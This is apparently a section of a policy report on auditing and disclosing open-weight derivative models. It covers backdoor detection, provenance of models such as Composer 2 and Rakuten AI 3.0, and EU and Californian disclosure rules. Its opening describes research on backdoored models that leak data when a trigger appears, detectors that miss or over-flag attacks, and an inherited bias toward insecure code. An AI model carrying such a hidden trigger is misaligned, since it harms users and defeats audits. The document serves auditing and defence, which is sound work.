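The simplest audit is to try many prompts and look for bad behaviour. CrowdStrike found the fault in R1's code this way, but it acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Its list of descriptions included Tibet and Taiwan because the company already suspected they mattered, so the audit would have missed a model that wrote worse code for a group nobody suspected, such as dentists.

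Detecting small effects also takes a lot of testing. By a standard calculation, a lab that wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% needs about 400 independent programs with the suspect phrase and 400 without it. Testing a hundred phrases would take more than 40,000 programs, and the lab would have to check each one for security holes.

Ordinary prompts reveal almost nothing about a backdoor. After all its training, the 7-billion-parameter model with the more durable backdoor attempted the leak in 76 of 100 tests with the trigger and in none of 100 without it. A clean result on 100 ordinary prompts suggests, with about 95% confidence, that a model misbehaves on fewer than 3% of such prompts, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when a prompt contains the trigger. Searches that make a model generate its own test topics reduce the need to guess, but the one that Rager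 and colleagues built detects only refusals.

Model diffing between the derivative and its upstream model shows what the added training changed, so it misses inherited quirks, which are present in both. To find these, the lab would have to compare the upstream model with its pretrained version, which may not be available, or with an unrelated model, which will differ in thousands of harmless ways. If a lab has the versions from before and after narrow training, the difference in their activations can reveal what the training was about, even on unrelated text.

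Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that subtracts the weights of one version of a model from those of another, finds the main directions of change, and flags any task that activates them to an unusual degree. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks for the software agents and 100% for the web agents, so its catch rate doesn't show that it can recognise an attack. The researchers blame the examples of normal activity they gave the detector, which didn't resemble the agents' real work closely enough. A second lab would face the same difficulty with a model whose training data it has never seen.

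A backdoor can leave traces inside a model after the bad behaviour has stopped. After Huang and colleagues' two-step treatment, one model again responded normally to the original trigger, but words connected with the trigger were still among the ten that its middle layers most strongly favoured. In another test, models trained to announce the trigger and then decline the malicious action still recognised the trigger every time. Further training could conceivably reconnect such a trigger to a harmful action, so a lab has reason to repeat its tests after each round of training. It also has reason to test quantized versions, since quantization brought political refusals back in one model. But Huang and colleagues found the traces by showing the model a trigger they already knew, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor can't do.

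## Do derivative releases say what they were built on?

Users can look for inherited faults much more easily if they know which model a lab started from. On Hugging Face, a developer can record the starting model in the "base_model" field and the training datasets in another. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, counted 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025. A base-model tag was present on 568,496 of them (29.6%), and a dataset tag on 136,890 (7.1%).

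### What the tags prove

Some untagged models were trained from scratch and have no upstream model to name, so the first figure doesn't mean that 70% of developers hide where their models came from. Many untagged models are probably experiments that nobody else uses, since only 7.7% of all the models had received even one "like". Nobody knows how many of the untagged models are derivatives, so the share of derivatives that name their upstream model is also unknown.

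A tag shows only that the uploader, or their training software, entered a name. The name can be wrong, so a tag can't settle a disagreement like the one between DeepSeek and NVIDIA over which version of Llama-3.1-8B DeepSeek started from. A tag also usually lists only the previous model in the chain. If 90% of developers named their starting model at each step, a four-step chain would be fully documented only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

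Dataset tags are weaker evidence, because a model still counts as tagged if its developer used fifty datasets and listed only one. Jewitt and colleagues also could not match every listed name to a dataset on the site. Among the models with at least one like, and the models those came from, they matched only 10,193 of the 12,514 different names.

### How documentation changes from parent to child

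Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the declared links among 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw family trees. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations, and some trees are nearly 40 generations deep. The researchers then compared each fine-tuned model's listed details with those of its parent.

The licence differed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences, such as Google's Gemma licence, to permissive or share-alike ones. Whether the upstream terms allow this is a separate legal question. The changes also make models harder to trace, because replacing a "gemma" label with "apache-2.0" removes a rough indication of where the model came from.

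Upstream developers often list many languages, while developers of derivatives tend to list a few, or only English. The derivatives may have lost much less ability than the shorter lists suggest. A derivative labelled "English" may still answer in Thai, and its developer may never have tested whether it refuses harmful requests in Thai.

A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its derivative's on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated. Automation may help document a derivative's origin, since training software can record which weights it loaded. But it can't record why the developer chose those weights or what faults the developer found in them.

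Laufer and colleagues could include only links that developers had declared. A derivative whose developer conceals its origin appears in the data as a model with no parent, so the trees describe the models on the site whose developers are more open about what they built on.

### Four releases from 2026

Four recent releases show how disclosure works for commercial models, though not all of them are safety-trained. Cursor trained its model for programming, and Harvey trained its model for legal work. Rakuten presented its model as a national achievement. Humain adapted its model to Arabic, with safety training still to come. These releases are still relevant because a model can inherit refusals and faults whatever the added training is for. A lab that trains for programming also has less reason to examine refusals than one that trains for safety.

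#### Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's better scores to the company's "first continued pretraining run" but didn't name the model Cursor started from.

VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer who posts as Fynn identified the base model within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that can display each request as it passes, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The identifier suggested that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with added reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

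Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the upstream model and the rest from Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to fix it for the next model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery and describes the quarter as a share of pretraining.

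Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), released later in March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor chose it over GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 based on the cost and speed of running each model and on three tests, which measured coding knowledge, the ability to keep track of edits to a file, and how well each model predicted Cursor's own code. None of the tests measured refusals or political bias.

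Cursor kept its promise in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. The product page, under Cursor's new name, Grok Build, also names it. But Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for the additional pretraining and fine-tuning, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes.

Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went to its own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot, up from three times for Composer 2.

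These shares don't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from each company. Wang and colleagues changed most of a model's refusals with very little compute, while long training on programming tasks may leave a political habit unchanged.

#### Rakuten AI 3.0

The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, two days before Composer 2. According to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), Rakuten presented it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, and a government programme for Japanese AI supported it.

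Within hours, developers opened the configuration file released with the weights and saw "deepseek_v3" listed as the model type. They also noticed that Rakuten had replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own. Rakuten then added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright, the only reply Huxiu describes.

Rakuten had published the file that revealed what its model was built on, so anyone who downloaded the weights could have found it. People who read only the announcement had no reason to look.

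#### Humain M3

Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released its M3 model in early September 2026. Huxiu reports that the company promoted it as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers recognised the name, because the Chinese company MiniMax had released its own M3 in June. Both models also had 428 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time. Sultan Alfaifi, who had posted the claim, then confirmed that Humain's model came from MiniMax's.

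The formal announcement gave more detail about the model's origin than the slogan did. In the version carried by GDN Online, Humain describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax" and gives its origin as the "MiniMax-M3 lineage". The added training used more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. The wording suggests that MiniMax did at least some of this training. If so, MiniMax could be the source of a new behavior that appears in Humain's model but not in the original.

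This case is the closest to a safety-trained derivative. Middle East AI News reports that Humain first offered the model as a research preview and plans to publish the weights after "safety alignment and fine-tuning". If Humain also published the weights from before that stage, outsiders could measure what the safety training changed. They could also compare those earlier weights with MiniMax's original to measure what the Arabic training changed.

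#### Tenet

Harvey, an American company that sells AI tools to law firms, released Tenet in August 2026 and declared that it was built on Kimi K3, so nobody had to uncover the base model. ifanr's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026) describes Tenet as the first model Harvey has made by further training open weights.

By naming the upstream model, Harvey could also show what its own training had achieved. In early results, Tenet completed nearly twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Harvey's test of legal work. Harvey could compare the two models on harmful requests or politically sensitive questions in the same way.

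Other companies have also disclosed what they built on. ifanr reports that the makers of the coding agent Devin acknowledged starting their SWE-1.7 model from Kimi K2.7. These examples suggest that disclosure became more normal after the Composer 2 dispute, but they leave out any developers who still conceal an upstream model.

### How outsiders establish a model's origin

#### Names and configuration files

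An internal identifier like the one Fynn found is strong evidence of a model's origin, because engineers choose such names for their own use and have little reason to mislead one another. But a company can rename a model in minutes, so a neutral name is not evidence that the model was built independently.

A configuration file describes the model's design, including the number of layers and the size of each. Software needs these details to run the weights, so they are harder to falsify than a name. But they are weaker evidence of where the weights came from, because a lab can copy a published design and train it from scratch. For example, ifanr reports that Thinking Machines based the design of its Inkling model partly on DeepSeek-V3 but trained its own weights.

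Commentators sometimes miss this difference. Huxiu treats the Indian company Sarvam AI's model as another model built on DeepSeek, partly because it uses a design feature and a training algorithm associated with DeepSeek. Both methods are public, so using them doesn't contradict Sarvam's claim to have trained from scratch. The evidence against Rakuten was stronger because Rakuten later acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright.

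#### Tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Derivatives usually keep the upstream tokenizer, because the model was trained on its numbering and would need retraining if that changed. If two models share a list of 100,000 tokens in the same order, one lab almost certainly copied the other's tokenizer or both copied a third. But a lab can reuse a tokenizer, as it can a design, in a model it trains from scratch.

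When a company doesn't release its weights, users may still see how many tokens it charges for a given text. Average counts are a poor guide to the base model. In a footnote to the Composer 2 launch post, Cursor described its tokens as similar in size to those of OpenAI's GPT models, although it built Composer 2 on Kimi. Exact counts for many unusual strings, such as rare names or long runs of punctuation, would distinguish tokenizers much better.

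#### Comparing weights

If both sets of weights are public, comparing them directly is the most reliable method. One simple measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the added training moves the weights at right angles to their original direction, the similarity between the upstream model and its derivative is

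$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

where *r* is the size of the change divided by the size of the upstream weights. The largest change that Altaf measured between a pretrained model and its instruct version was 13%, which gives a similarity of 0.99. Even a change as large as the weights themselves would leave it at 0.71. For two unrelated random matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the similarity would typically be about 0.0002. Real weights are not purely random, so a careful test also compares unrelated models of the same design.

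A developer could hide the match by reordering the units inside each layer, together with their connections. The model would behave as before, but a position-by-position comparison would fail until someone realigned the units. High similarity also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third.

A similar calculation can often show whether a lab started from the pretrained model or the instruct model, which affects the refusals that the derivative inherits. With *W_p*, *W_i* and *W_d* as the weights of the pretrained model, the instruct model and the derivative, the calculation is

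$$c = \frac{(W_d - W_p)\cdot(W_i - W_p)}{\lVert W_i - W_p\rVert^2}$$

*c* should be close to 1 if the lab started from the instruct model, because the derivative then contains the whole change from instruct training, and close to 0 if the lab started from the pretrained model. Separate training runs can push the weights in partly similar directions, so a value near the middle would be hard to interpret. The weights of all three models in the dispute between DeepSeek and NVIDIA are public, so anyone with enough computer memory could try to settle it this way.

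#### Comparing outputs

Composer 2's weights are not public, so outsiders can compare only its answers. A tester can collect prompts that the suspected upstream model answers unusually, then count how often Composer 2 gives the same answers. The tester then repeats the count with 19 unrelated models in place of the suspected one. If the suspected model matches better than all the others, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20, assuming every model was equally likely to come first.

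Models that give similar answers often don't share weights, because one may have been trained on the other's answers. Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of Inkling's training, so Inkling might resemble Kimi in a test that compares their outputs. Added training can also hide a real connection by changing a model's answers. Output tests are therefore better at suggesting which models to investigate than at proving where the weights came from.

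#### Asking the model

Asking the model who made it is the easiest test, but the answer is weak evidence. A model has no access to a record of its own training, so it answers from patterns in its training text and from any system prompt. The second lab can change both. A few hundred training examples that give the new company's name may be enough to replace the old answer.

A model's output can also name a company that had nothing to do with its weights. A model may call itself ChatGPT because its training data included ChatGPT conversations from the web, and a model trained on Kimi's answers may call itself Kimi. An unexpected name is a reason to check the configuration file or the weights, but they are worth checking even when the model gives the expected name.

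### Whether the upstream model matters to users

Developers publish open weights so that others can build on them, and the upstream developers in these cases seem pleased with the result. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor on Composer 2 and called such use "the open model ecosystem we love to support". It added that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), technology analyst Chen Jing argues that open models let countries that started late build advanced AI at a manageable cost.

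A company can also argue that customers should judge the finished product. Cursor says it did most of the training, and a programmer can see whether the model's code works without knowing where the weights came from.

This is a good argument for being allowed to build on Kimi, but not for leaving Kimi out of the announcement. The Decoder likewise sees nothing wrong with fine-tuning an open model and objects only to selling it under a new brand without saying so. Customers can't test for inherited behaviour that they don't know to expect. CrowdStrike already suspected that political subjects affected DeepSeek-R1's code, so it tested for this and found that the model wrote less secure code for customers in Tibet. A company that buys an American coding tool has little reason to run the same test unless it knows that the tool was built on a Chinese model.

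Knowing the upstream model makes such testing much easier, because a customer can start with the faults other people have already found in it and run the same prompts on both models to see which remain. For Tenet, one obvious test is whether it treats requests about political activity in China differently from the same requests about other countries, as Kimi K2.6 did. Kimi K3 may behave differently, but a law firm with clients in China would have good reason to check.

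Developers may fear that customers will reject a Chinese upstream model without any testing. VentureBeat argues that companies have an incentive to hide where a model came from, especially if it came from China. But country of origin alone is a poor guide to what a derivative inherits, since Chinese models varied widely in Ito and Takaguchi's tests. A customer needs the exact name and version of the upstream model to use such results.

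## What must a derivative release disclose, and what would be enough?

A developer can follow every rule that applies to a derivative and still leave out most of what users need to test it. Licences mainly ensure that the upstream developer gets credit, and disclosure laws mainly cover training data and very large models. Users also need results for the derivative and its upstream model on the same tests.

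### What the licences require

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, both standard software licences. Meta and Moonshot wrote their own terms. The table shows what each licence requires of someone who releases a derivative.

| Licence | Notices | Name of the derivative | Public display |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Copyright notice and licence text | No rule | None |
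| Apache 2.0 | Licence text, existing notices and a statement that files have changed | No general right to use the upstream developer's trademarks | None |
| Llama 3.3 | A copy of the licence and a set copyright notice | Must begin with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
| Kimi K2.5 | Same as MIT | No rule | "Kimi K2.5", for large products only |

The MIT licence has one condition, that its notices "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A lab can meet it with a text file in the download. The lab doesn't have to mention DeepSeek in its announcement, say which version it used or describe what it changed. Rakuten seems to have failed to meet even this condition when it replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own.

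Under Apache 2.0, changed files must also "carry prominent notices stating that You changed the files", but the notices don't have to describe the changes. The license's trademark rule allows descriptions of a work's origin, so it doesn't stop a lab from saying that its model derives from Qwen.

Meta's licence requires the most publicity. Developers must display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, user interface, blog post, "about" page or product documentation. They must also start the model's name with "Llama", even if they only trained it on Llama's outputs, so the name doesn't show whether a model contains Meta's weights. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B doesn't follow the naming rule exactly, because "Llama" comes near the end of its name.

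Moonshot's extra condition applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, which must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in the user interface. This matters for hosted products such as Composer 2, because their users never receive the weights and so would never see an MIT notice. (Cursor used Kimi through a commercial partnership, which may have had different terms.)

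None of the four licences requires a developer to publish test results.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is normally the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and offers it on the EU market under its own name. According to a European Commission FAQ, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

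The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Systemic risk* is the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

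The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model as a practical sign of a significant change. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of data takes more computation for a larger model. It also expects modifications on this scale to use a lot of new data and to change a model's risks in ways the original provider couldn't foresee.

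If a second lab doesn't know how much computing power the upstream developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fallback threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the upstream model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

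### Why safety training falls far below the threshold

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 by training it on about 460,000 examples. If the examples averaged 1,500 tokens and Microsoft went through them once, the training took

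$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (460{,}000 \times 1{,}500) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is 1.1 × 10²⁴, so Microsoft's training was about 7,000 times below the threshold.

The length of the examples is an assumption, but even if they were ten times as long and Microsoft trained on them three times, the training would still be only about 1/240 of the threshold. Even the lower fallback figure is more than 200 times the original estimate.

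Counting the computing power used to generate the training data doesn't change the result much either. In another FAQ, the European Commission says developers must count the computing power used to generate synthetic data that isn't public. R1 generated the answers in Microsoft's training data, and generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the same rule applies to modifications, this would add a third to the total, which would still be less than 1/5,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, Microsoft would have needed about 4.9 trillion tokens, or 3.3 billion examples of the assumed length.

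Training can greatly change a model's refusals with even less computation. Wang and colleagues' STAR-1 training of an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. Even if each card performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/1,500 of the lower fallback threshold.

By contrast, Cursor's own training of Composer 2, by its account, used about three times as much computing power as the upstream model's training, or nine times the threshold. A company that spends months training a model to write code can therefore become a provider, but one that changes most of a model's refusals in an afternoon almost certainly won't.

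The one-third figure is only an indication, so a smaller modification could in principle count as a significant change. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, says the Commission intends to assess such changes case by case. The change most likely to qualify is probably training that removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk, since that could greatly increase the danger without using much computing power. But the Commission's FAQ on the guidelines says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and mentions only the compute threshold. A lab that makes an ordinary model refuse more often has little reason to expect the Commission to treat it as a provider.

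### What a modifier owes above the threshold

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. The guidelines limit its technical documentation to information about the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary to the data it added. This seems fair, because a second lab can't describe training data it has never seen. But it means the lab can fully document its own work without covering any fault it inherited.

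The modifier is meant to add to documentation the upstream developer has already written, but with open models that documentation may not exist. The provider of a model without systemic risk doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or product developers if it releases the weights under a free and open-source licence, doesn't charge for the model, and publishes information about the model's design and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The Commission argues that an open release already provides a high level of transparency, though it also acknowledges in the guidelines that such a release may reveal little about the data used to train or modify the model.

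Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1's weights under the MIT licence. If the model's training had been 7,000 times larger, Microsoft could probably have used the same exemption, and would then have had to publish only a summary of the data it added.

The exemption depends on the licence. The guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, so Llama models probably don't qualify. Kimi K2.5 is a harder case because Moonshot's condition also depends on the size of the product but only requires attribution, which the guidelines allow.

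### Who updates the documentation below the threshold?

It isn't clear that anyone has to document changes that fall below the threshold. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible. It thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider is responsible, even for changes it didn't make. But modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they changed, and developers who publish open weights often won't know that a derivative exists.

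If the upstream developer did the same safety training itself, the Commission would treat the result as a new version of the same model, and the developer would normally have to update its documentation. When a second lab does the training, this duty may in practice fall on nobody. Orrick notes that models fine-tuned on new data can have different biases and risks, so this gap could undermine the Act's transparency rules.

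Orrick suggests closing the gap by contract. A licence could require modifiers to report their changes, submit to audits and share the cost of updating the documentation. This could work for commercial licences, but these conditions might make an open licence too restrictive to qualify for the exemption. They would also be very hard to enforce against thousands of people who can download the weights without contacting the developer.

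It is also unclear how much a new brand name matters. Orrick sees a possible exception for a modified model released under the modifier's own name, because EU product guidance can treat the modifier as the manufacturer in that case. This exception would cover many of the derivatives in this report, including MAI-DS-R1 and Namazu. But the guidelines require a significant change and don't mention a new name as an alternative. *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by another law firm, CMS, considers a company that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells it in a chatbot under its own brand. It concludes that the company is responsible for the chatbot but doesn't become a provider of the model.

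CMS advises such companies to record why their changes fall below the threshold. The record may help if a regulator asks, but customers won't see it unless the company publishes it.

Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one company's successive modifications count together toward the threshold. If different companies modify the model in turn, each company's change might be small enough to stay below the threshold, even when the final model behaves very differently from the first.

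Under one rule, a company that builds another developer's model into a product and sells the product in the EU becomes the responsible provider if that developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use.

### What has changed since enforcement began

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) summarises the procedural rules for the Commission's evaluations, which it adopted on 20 July.

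The EU AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. This channel could help a second lab that can't get information from an upstream provider, but it doesn't help a customer find out about a modifier that isn't a provider.

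The AI Office still expects to resolve most problems through technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when the discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The modifier rule itself seems to be the same. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems and banned apps that create fake nude images, among other changes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists these amendments, and none concerns companies that modify models. (Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page dates their publication to 18 July 2025.)

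Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-R1 and MAI-DS-R1 both came out before the 2025 date, so even a clear duty to document them might not apply yet.

### Which American rules cover fine-tuned models

California's AB 2013 covers fine-tuning. As enacted in 2024, it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data when they make a generative AI system available to Californians. The law's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies an artificial intelligence system or service". A substantial modification is a new version or update that "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning". The law has no compute threshold, so a short round of safety training could qualify if it changed the model's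 refusals enough.

The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether the developer used synthetic data. It doesn't have to name the model that generated the synthetic data or include any test results. The law doesn't expressly require the developer to name its upstream model, although naming the data sources might reveal it.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires more information about the finished model but applies only to "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the operations used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier model. Before releasing a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a frontier developer must publish a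 report that includes the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

By the estimate above, DeepSeek's pretraining used about a thirtieth of this amount, so the law does not cover MAI-DS-R1. Even a lab that fine-tunes a frontier model may not be covered. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this seems to refer to the developer's own training.

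By contrast, federal procurement guidance applies when agencies buy a model. Memorandum M-26-04, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025, tells them to obtain documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. The executive order behind it defines a large language model as "a generative AI model trained on vast, diverse datasets" that can answer prompts in natural language. This definition doesn't exclude fine-tuned models. But the guidance covers sales to the government, so it doesn't require a company to publish anything for other customers, and the standard documents don't have to compare a derivative with its upstream model.

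### What would be enough

A useful release would contain six things:

1. **The exact upstream version.** This should identify the particular files, and state whether they contain a pretrained or an instruct model. The disagreement between DeepSeek and NVIDIA about one starting model shows why a family name is too vague.
2. **The added data and who or what generated it.** The developer can describe the topics and amounts without publishing the examples. If a model wrote the answers, its name tells users which other habits to look for.
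3. **Results for the upstream model and the derivative, side by side.** Both models should answer the same harmful requests, harmless lookalikes and political questions, under the same conditions. The developer should report refusals lost as well as gained.
4. **The languages tested.** The results should be separate for each language, and the developer should list the languages that the model can use but nobody tested.
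5. **Known inherited faults.** These include faults that other people have published, with a note on whether they remain in the derivative.
6. **Results for quantized copies.** A developer that distributes or serves the model at lower precision should repeat the main tests on that version, since censorship returned when Perplexity quantized its 70-billion-parameter model.

This disclosure would be enough for a customer to pick known faults in the upstream model and check whether the derivative has them. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. It also wouldn't show which developer's training caused each refusal, because finding that out takes the extra training runs described earlier.

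### How MAI-DS-R1 measures up

Microsoft has published more about MAI-DS-R1 than many developers do about their derivatives, but the information is spread over several pages.

| What users need | What Microsoft disclosed |
|---|---|
| Exact upstream version | The model card names DeepSeek-R1 (671B), but the data summary doesn't mention DeepSeek |
| Added data and its source | The card and data summary give the size and purpose of both datasets, but neither names the model that wrote the answers |
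| Side-by-side results | The card compares general ability, blocked topics and harmful requests |
| Languages tested | The test of blocked topics covered 11 languages, which the card doesn't name |
| Known inherited faults | The card gives only a general warning |
| Quantized copies | The card gives no separate results |

The comparison with the original R1 is the most useful part of the card because it gives users direct evidence that the added training changed how the model responds to political questions and harmful requests. But Microsoft doesn't describe any test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so users can't tell whether the safety training made the model refuse too much.

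The data summary, which Microsoft (2025) last updated on 10 December 2025, is much less helpful. It lists the amount of text in the training data as "Not applicable" because text "is not part of the training data". A few lines later, it lists both sets of training examples under "other" data, though they would normally count as text. It also confirms that Microsoft used synthetic data but doesn't identify the source.

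According to Microsoft's Azure catalogue page for *MAI-DS-R1*, DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning and final answers for both datasets. The safety requests came from the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 dataset, but R1 wrote new replies to them. The model card describes the safety examples as coming from Tulu 3, so a reader would naturally assume that MAI-DS-R1 learned the Institute's refusals.

When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on its own uncorrected safety replies, its rate of harmful answers hardly fell. Microsoft reports a clear improvement in safety, so it may have prompted R1 specially or filtered out the bad replies. Unless Microsoft discloses whether it did either, another lab can't tell which part of the method worked.

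Several questions in the data summary closely match AB 2013, including whether the data contains information about groups of consumers and when Microsoft first used it. Microsoft added the summary three weeks before the law's deadline of 1 January 2026. If Microsoft wrote the summary to comply with the law, the required disclosure contains less information about the model's origin than the card it had already published voluntarily.

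The warning about inherited faults is also too general. Microsoft says that R1's earlier limitations remain, "including security considerations", but recommends MAI-DS-R1 for writing code. CrowdStrike published its findings about R1's insecure code in November 2025. Microsoft was still updating its documents the following month, so it could have mentioned these findings and reported whether MAI-DS-R1 had the same fault.

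Microsoft also distributes a lower-precision version, and its card correctly lists DeepSeek-R1 as the base model. Users can therefore see where the weights came from, but they also need to know whether the model still gives uncensored answers after the conversion.

Some of this disclosure would take little space. Microsoft's newer *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* states that some of the model's languages were "inherited from MAI-Code-1-Flash", another Microsoft model. Microsoft could add one sentence saying whether it tested the model's refusals in those languages.

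### Objections and replies

#### Cost

Even small developers should be able to afford this, because naming the upstream model and describing the added data costs almost nothing, and the tests need little computing power. Suppose a lab uses the 3,200-prompt test in eight languages suggested earlier for SEA-LION, and each prompt takes 1,500 tokens. Running the test ten times each on the upstream model, the derivative and a quantized copy would take about 10¹⁹ operations for models of R1's size, or roughly 7% of the estimate for Microsoft's training.

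The larger expense is paying people to translate the prompts and check the answers. A hobbyist uploading an experiment can't reasonably pay for that in eight languages. It would make sense to expect the first two items from everyone and the full list from companies that sell a derivative or have many users. Labs that build on the same upstream model could also share test results for that model, so each would have to test only its own derivative.

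artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes even the full EU duties for model providers as manageable. The Commission is right to worry about burdening every developer who fine-tunes a model, but it could require this much without making them all providers.

#### Trade secrets

The list requires only the topics, amounts and origin of the training examples. A lab can keep the examples themselves private, which matters because it may have spent a lot of money finding out which ones work, and competitors would like to see them. The upstream model's name is hard to keep secret, since outsiders identified the models behind Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 within hours.

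Publishing detailed test results is a more serious concern. A list of the exact prompts that get past a model's refusals would help people misuse the model, and other developers could train their models to pass those particular tests. The lab can avoid most of this by publishing failure rates for each type of harm and language, and sharing the prompts only with the upstream developer, regulators or independent testers.

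#### Missing information from upstream

A second lab can't pass on test results it never received, and upstream developers rarely publish them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had a result published at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure. The companies may have done more testing in private, but a lab that downloads the weights can't see those results.

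The review includes the developers of the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, which many of the derivatives in this report build on. It doesn't show whether American or European developers do better.

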